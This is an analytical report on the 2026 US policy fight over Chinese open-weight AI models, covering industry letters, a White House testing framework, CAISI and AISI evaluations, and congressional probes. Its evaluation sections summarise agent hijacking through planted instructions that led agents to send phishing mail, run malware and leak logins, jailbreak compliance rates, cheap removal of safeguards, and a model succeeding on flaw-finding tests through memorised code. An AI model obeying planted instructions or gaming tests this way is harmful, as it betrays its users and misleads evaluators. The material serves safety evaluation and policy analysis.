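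The letter does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out. Its title and most of its arguments are about American leadership, although the immediate threat was to Chinese models. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still want to keep K3 out of American companies if American open models could do the same work. The startups said they wanted the Chinese models because the American alternatives were not good or cheap enough.

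Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. This supports the argument that open models are useful for defence, because it shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse their requests. Attackers also benefit from such a model, so the incident does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

Sacks, who still had influence with Trump, opposed restrictions because he thought the existing policy was working. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop", he wrote on X, adding that the United States would keep winning if it did not sabotage itself with unnecessary rules. He also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies promote safety rules that make it harder for others to compete.

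### Amodei and OpenAI

Many people suspected Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a post Anthropic published on July 27. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the models were open, since the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army could use. He also worried that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thought open weights increased that risk. But he pointed out that barring legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from downloading them.

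Amodei proposed three other measures. The first two were to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The third was to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and to exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

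Amodei agreed with much of the companies' letter but rejected the claim that wide access to AI necessarily favours defenders. He expected biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The letter's best examples come from software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Both sides could therefore be right about different dangers, which supports testing for each danger separately.

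Amodei's testing proposal would apply the same rules to open and closed models, but it would affect open ones more. If testers found that a model could help with a dangerous experiment, a closed developer could block such requests, monitor its users and still release the model. Anyone could remove those safeguards from an open model, so its developer would have to take the ability out of the weights or not publish them. For the most dangerous models, the test would amount to a case-by-case ban on open release. Amodei could reply that this reflects a real difference in risk, and he mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer. Still, the unequal effect helps explain why supporters of open models did not find his post very reassuring.

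OpenAI's position was less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that OpenAI had not described. The spokesperson also said that progress in Chinese open models was no argument against openness. OpenAI had its own open model and had warned officials about distillation. Brockman said he had not discussed a ban with the administration, but the New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. That report does not necessarily contradict Amodei, since chip controls and penalties for distillation also restrict Chinese rivals.

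### Who stood to gain

Most of the American participants had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were expecting to go public within months. Cheap, capable open models threatened to push down their prices just as investors were examining their accounts. A crackdown would probably have helped both companies, whatever their reasons for worrying about safety.

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when many companies run their own copies. Huang had praised Chinese open models as "excellent", according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as an alternative model for one of its Copilot products, according to Cotton. The startups wanted to keep their costs down. Investors that signed the companies' letter, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, own shares in startups. Sacks also worked in venture capital before he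 joined the government.

Google had interests on both sides. It sells its closed Gemini models and owns a stake in Anthropic, but also rents computers to companies that run open models. It signed the letter after many of its customers and competitors had.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. Those interests probably explain why so many companies became involved so quickly. But officials cannot judge from them whether K3 is dangerous or whether attackers would benefit most from its release.

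### The retreat and the meeting of August 4

The administration backed away from a ban after the protests. The New York Times reported that the administration had turned to making American models more competitive, and that people in the industry expected no tough measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September. BIS kept investigating, and talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were only preliminary, an official told The Information. The government could still carry out Bessent's threat but had not done so.

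On August 4 White House officials met representatives of leading AI companies to discuss the testing framework that the June order required. People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that it covered closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing before release. This would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have models good enough to qualify. Ramkumar's sources expected disagreements about what counted as state of the art. Industry executives told him it would be risky to skip the voluntary review, particularly if someone found a safety problem later.

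The framework exempted open models, but news organisations described the exemption differently. Ramkumar wrote that it applied to open models made by American companies. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the White House had told the companies it would exempt their Chinese rivals' open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy did not apply to open-weight models at all, and CNN likewise described a general exemption that included Chinese models.

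These reports are compatible if the exemption depends on openness rather than nationality. The Journal and Bloomberg would then each have described part of a general rule. Chinese open models would be outside the framework for two reasons, since it covers only closed models and only American ones. This is the most likely reading, but the White House had not published the framework, and Bloomberg reported that it might never do so.

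The White House gave no public explanation for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to giving one at a security conference in Las Vegas, where he said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the wider aim as managing security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses to China. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. If none of them came near the NSA's threshold, exempting them would make no difference to testing at first.

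The exemption could change. CNN's sources said that open models were outside the review "at least for now". The June order defines covered models by their abilities and does not mention openness, so Trump could include open models without signing another order. Bessent had also proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. Companies would have a significant say over its safety reviews. It was unclear whether this plan would become part of the framework or cover open models.

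### Whether the exemption makes sense

The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models. Moonshot could decline to join a voluntary American programme, and the government could not then make it wait 30 days. Officials can still download the weights of a Chinese open model and study it without the developer's help. CAISI was already publishing tests of Chinese models, although CNN wrote that the exemption left this part of the market "unmonitored". The government lacks access to these models before release, but inviting their developers to join a voluntary programme would probably not have provided it.

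The exemption makes no difference to an American open model below the NSA's threshold, because its developer would not have had to submit it anyway. The difficult case is an American open model above the threshold. Suppose two American companies each finish a model that can break into a common type of industrial control system, and neither company knows it. One plans to sell access, and government testers find the problem during their review. The company delays the release while the manufacturer repairs the control systems. If the testers miss the problem, the company can still restrict or withdraw the model once somebody finds it. The other company plans to publish its weights, so its model is exempt from testing. By the time anyone discovers the problem, thousands of people may have copies, and the only remedy left is to repair every affected control system.

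Testing before release is therefore more useful for the open model, but the framework's request for it applies only to the closed one. NTIA reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it recommended testing some models before their developers published the weights.

A defender of the exemption could say that such a model did not exist in August 2026, and that officials would get warning from tests of closed models before open ones caught up. K3's poor results in the hacking test support this. But K3 had come close to Fable 5 in other respects only about a month after Fable's release, so the warning might be short. Tests of closed models also don't show whether a particular open model has reached the same level. The exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only to open models below the threshold, where the June order's own definition would have put the line.

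Another defence is that a review would handicap American open developers against Chinese ones. Sacks made a broader version of this argument in August, when he said a regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the departments that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and said China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). But he was arguing against compulsory regulation, and the June framework was voluntary. A developer confident in its model could take part, wait up to 30 days and then publish. The wait could matter in a market where a new model may lead for only a few weeks, but few developers would face it if the threshold was high.

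An exempt developer can still ask CAISI to test its model. A careful company might do so, particularly if it feared a letter from the Commerce Department like the one Anthropic received, but less careful companies would have less reason to, because the framework does not call for exempt developers to submit their models.

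## What government tests of Chinese open models found, 2025 to 2026

CAISI published five tests of Chinese open models between September 2025 and July 2026. The tests differ in what CAISI measured and which American models it used for comparison.

| Published | Chinese models | Main American comparison models | What CAISI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 (closed), gpt-oss (open) | Capability, cost, security, censorship, downloads |
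| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 and Opus 4 (closed), gpt-oss (open) | Capability, censorship, downloads |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 (closed) | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (closed) | Capability, security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The best closed models at hacking | Hacking only, jointly with Britain |

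### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI started with DeepSeek, two months after the AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese frontier models. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

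CAISI found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

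The hijacking result should worry any company that wants to give a DeepSeek agent access to its email. The jailbreak result matters less, because anyone can train the refusals out of any open model, including American ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". That was true of the closed American models, but CAISI's next evaluation showed that it was much less true of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

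### Kimi K2 Thinking and the American open model

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
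|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, and the older V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six. An American business that wanted an open model in late 2025 would therefore often have got better results from a Chinese one. But Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its first month.

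CAISI also found that censorship depended on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but 7% when it asked in English.

CAISI's 2026 score tables for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no American open models. The omission is unfortunate because officials considering restrictions on Chinese models needed to know how much American users would lose by switching to American open models.

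### How CAISI calculated an eight-month lag

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model gets a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI chooses the scores that best fit the observed successes and failures.

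On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14 to 1, so it should solve the task about 93% of the time. The eight-month gap is the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and V4 Pro, which performed about equally well.

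DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with two-month-old American models. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also used some tasks that developers could not have trained on. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The wider gap on PortBench may partly reflect how hard the two tests are, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that use only public benchmarks.

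DeepSeek compared better on cost than it had in 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that were much weaker or cost much more per token.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Some early accounts suggested that GLM-5.2 was almost as dangerous as the best closed models. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that it matched one of America's most restricted AI systems at finding software flaws. Axios (2026) reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, also found that it performed as well as leading American models on their tests.

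CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a larger gap when the model had to turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit. The test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards points for each stage of an attack it completes. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. This is consistent with the earlier results, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, and about as good at it as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Overall, GLM-5.2 was comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

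GLM-5.2 was much more secure than the DeepSeek models of 2025, which shows that Chinese open models need not have poor security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but it resisted tailored attacks less well than the closed American models did.

Its safeguards against misuse were patchy. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, which didn't have an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. (CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.)

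CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the results apply to a company that does the same, and may not apply to Z.ai's hosted service. CAISI left the model's trained refusals intact, so someone who removed them would get more help than these results suggest.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) four days before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

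The two institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. The test showed that K3 could break into a small, weakly defended network once given initial access. It might do much worse against a well-run company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

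### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

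The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network that AISI and CAISI also used for K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking. The estimate therefore describes the best open model of the summer better than open models in general. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

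AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so closed models' lead was shrinking. But it warned that these results could not predict whether open models would make the same large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a weaker model may be able to make up for some of its failures by trying more often, if the failed attempts don't alert the target.

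### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the company used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from further training. On its exploit benchmarks, the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance.

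NIST, CAISI's parent body, identified GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also cites a stronger claim from an unnamed "American frontier AI developer" that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) identifies the developer as Anthropic. NIST's finding compares GLM-5.3 only with other open models, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's claim.

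Anthropic's main evidence was that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), while Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). Chance could easily explain the difference. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Z.ai's own figures are broadly consistent with those from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to make a Chinese open model look dangerous. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in its own version of the test. Z.ai had a different reason to want a high score, which was to sell its model, but it admitted that GLM-5.3 was well behind the newer Mythos 5, which scored 78%.

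The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so its results are more consistent with open models trailing closed ones by about eight months than by four.

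Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and found that GLM-5.3 often spotted them by comparing the altered code with the original, which it had memorised. Remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that succeeds this way might do much worse on a company's private software. Memorised code mostly affects tests of finding flaws. ExploitBench is less affected because it tells the model where the flaw is, although a model could still have memorised public discussions of how to exploit it.

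The evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3, an open model, had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It does not show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking in general.

### The September advisory on distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on how Chinese companies had obtained some of their models' abilities. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed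 which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The advisory was far more specific than Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot in July, but it did not report tests of the models.

According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This claim is more plausible for the later stages of training, which need much less data, than for training as a whole. Even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3, so those models can't have supplied most of the data. Z.ai made all of GLM-5.3's gains in the later stages, but this doesn't show that it used answers from American models.

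If the agencies are right, some of the abilities in Chinese open models came from closed American models, and restricting American open weights would not prevent this.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone hacked several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

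The committee's account links the breaches to a DeepSeek model, but not necessarily to its open weights. The attacker could have used DeepSeek's own paid service instead of downloading the model. The account also doesn't establish how much the model contributed. The attacker might have succeeded with an American model or with conventional tools such as Metasploit. The breaches are a reason to take CAISI's and AISI's results seriously, but weak evidence about marginal risk.

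### Whether the findings meet the 2024 conditions

NTIA's test in 2024 was whether the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The baselines were closed models, other technology and existing open models.

The censorship and hijacking results concern flaws that affect a model's own users, so they have little to do with this test. They might justify keeping DeepSeek out of a government office, but not stopping an American company from publishing a model without those flaws.

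The hacking results are more relevant, and GLM-5.3 probably passes two of the three comparisons. It adds to the risk from closed models because anyone can download it, whereas Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview. According to the House committee, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. GLM-5.3 also seems clearly more dangerous than earlier open models, since K3 built no complete exploits in the July test.

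Comparing GLM-5.3 with other technology is harder, because nobody has published a test in which one group of amateurs used the model and another used a search engine and free hacking tools. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to turn publicly known browser flaws into a working exploit. It took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model running time and $20.40. That is cheap, but the researchers presumably knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful answer.

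The findings meet NTIA's conditions for closer monitoring, and they make a much stronger case for restricting the most capable hacking models than the evidence NTIA had in 2024. They don't show that the risks of open weights as a whole substantially outweigh the benefits, and none of the tests assessed those benefits, such as how much the same abilities help security teams. NTIA also hadn't given officials a threshold for hacking.

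NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning worked fairly well in this case. Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. But that left defenders only about four months to prepare, less than the six to 18 months that commenters had estimated in 2024. GLM-5.3 also showed that a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking ability in about two months without training a new base model, so a test of one version can go out of date quickly, particularly when other people can train the published weights further.

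### What an American restriction could achieve

The US government cannot recall GLM-5.3 or require Z.ai to apply for a licence before publishing the next version. Banning American open models of similar ability would achieve very little, because attackers would use GLM-5.3 instead.

A restriction could still matter for an American model that was much better at hacking than any published one. If the government stopped a developer from publishing a model as good as the best closed ones, and AISI's estimate held, a Chinese company would publish something similar four to seven months later. That delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair important software. The restriction would also deny security researchers an American model they could run and study themselves, and some would probably use Chinese models instead.

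In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. If China imposed them, American developers might become the main source of new open models near the frontier, and an American restriction could keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for much longer than a few months.

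## September to December 2026, limits on Chinese models and plans for American ones

After the July dispute over a general ban, the administration and members of Congress moved towards narrower limits on Chinese models, mostly in government work, and help for American open models. Of the measures in the table, only the order against DeepSeek was binding by early December.

| Measure | Status | What it means for a private American company |
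|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Ordered in July under a 2018 law, public since October | No DeepSeek in products or work for those agencies |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill, advancing in September | Encouragement to use American open models |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill, introduced in October | No Chinese models in products for federal agencies |
| Twelve recommendations by two House chairmen | Proposed in November | No Chinese models in federal contract work or in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure |
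| Compulsory disclosure | Reported in November to be under consideration | A duty to say publicly which Chinese models it uses |

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was moving through Congress by early September. It aimed to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies could still use Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen despite the warnings. The warnings would be most useful if they named particular models, since CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. The White House gave open models less attention in its own planning that summer, and a strategy OSTP published in August doesn't mention open weights.

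### The order against DeepSeek

On July 24, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued a binding order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Nvidia and other companies published their letter defending open weights the same day. The department did not make the order public until October 19, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

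Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude technology suppliers it considers a security risk. He acted on the recommendation of an interagency council set up under the act. His order doesn't cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or civilian agencies' national security systems.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and website. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists them: DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, collects personal information when people create accounts, and could pass what federal employees type to the Chinese authorities. These reasons, like those for the agency bans of 2025, don't apply to downloaded weights. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cited was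 about DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). CAISI's finding that attackers could easily hijack DeepSeek agents would have been better evidence, because that weakness is in the weights.

The order nevertheless seems to cover the weights. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it as requiring agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording would naturally include an American company's help-desk software that runs a downloaded copy of R1 in Virginia. It is less clear whether it includes a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software written with DeepSeek's help.

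*DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley, explains that many companies with civilian contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek, and report anything they find within three business days. Agencies had 60 days from July 24 to ask for exceptions. That deadline passed on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public, so a contractor that relied on DeepSeek probably had no chance to ask its agency to apply.

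### The House investigation

On November 20, two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They had begun their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen also drew on classified briefings, closed meetings with agencies and academics, and consultations with frontier AI developers. Some of those developers presumably compete with Chinese models for customers.

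| Company | Chinese model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various uses, each with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | The base for Composer 2, Cursor's own coding model |

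Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees had started with two companies already known to use Chinese models. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* recounts that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap", and that Anysphere had disclosed its use of Kimi before the letters went out. The cases are good evidence of why companies choose these models and how they run them, but they can't show how many companies use them.

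All three companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open ones (Uren, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese open models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

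DoorDash's 25 model families are weak evidence of heavy dependence, because $5,000 is a low threshold for a company of its size. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. It said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer.

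Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". Political pressure and a change of owner may both have contributed. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, and it has less need of Moonshot's models because it develops its own, Grok.

The investigation did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

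### How much Americans use Chinese models

The committees' most striking figure on use comes from OpenRouter, the service that directs requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests it received from America went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If "most" refers to the requests and means more than half, the Chinese share was somewhere between 30% and 60%. (This isn't the same as the National Law Review's mid-2026 figure, which put Chinese models alone at about 61% of OpenRouter's traffic.)

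The committees warned that spending through such services could "drastically understate" use of Chinese models, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries are probably an example. But OpenRouter's figures can also overstate the Chinese share. Its customers want to compare models and switch between them, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

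The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. Downloads include self-hosted models, which OpenRouter misses, but they are better evidence of interest in Chinese models than of dependence on them, because many don't lead to continued use. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and a model they tested for an afternoon counts the same as one a company runs for a year. Small models probably also get more downloads than large ones, since more people can run them.

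### The price gap

The committees said American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The ratio depends heavily on the models compared. At the prices Fortune gave in July, Fable 5 cost about 57 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4, but only about three times as much as Kimi K3.

Two other problems make 30 a poor estimate of what companies save. The comparison is between paid services, and Uren points out that the committees didn't evaluate the cost of running downloaded models on private computers. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so it has to compare the cost of those servers with what OpenAI or Anthropic would charge. Businesses also care about the cost of a finished task, so a cheap model loses some of its advantage if it needs more tokens or fails more often. In CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on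 some benchmarks and more expensive on others.

In the most recent independent ranking of open models that the committees reviewed, the best American model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This ranking is more informative than the price gap because a company that wants to customise a model and run it on its own servers can't choose the best closed American models. The quality of open models matters more to such a company than how their prices compare with those of closed models.

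### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compared Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but mostly small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen described a similar pattern with drones from the Chinese company DJI, and feared that the government would again respond too late.

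The comparison explains how a cheap foreign product can spread before Washington decides whether it is safe, but it works much less well for espionage. Network equipment carries customers' calls and data, and its manufacturer often supplies software updates for years, which gives it continuing access. An AI model's weights are numbers in a file that can't connect to Beijing by themselves, and Alibaba can't change Airbnb's copy of Qwen after Airbnb has downloaded it. According to IANS, the committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers.

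The committees found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The chairmen cited it because American companies use some of the same model families. That may be a reason to distrust the developers, but the project also shows that the models can be used without a connection to them. An American company can isolate its copy in the same way.

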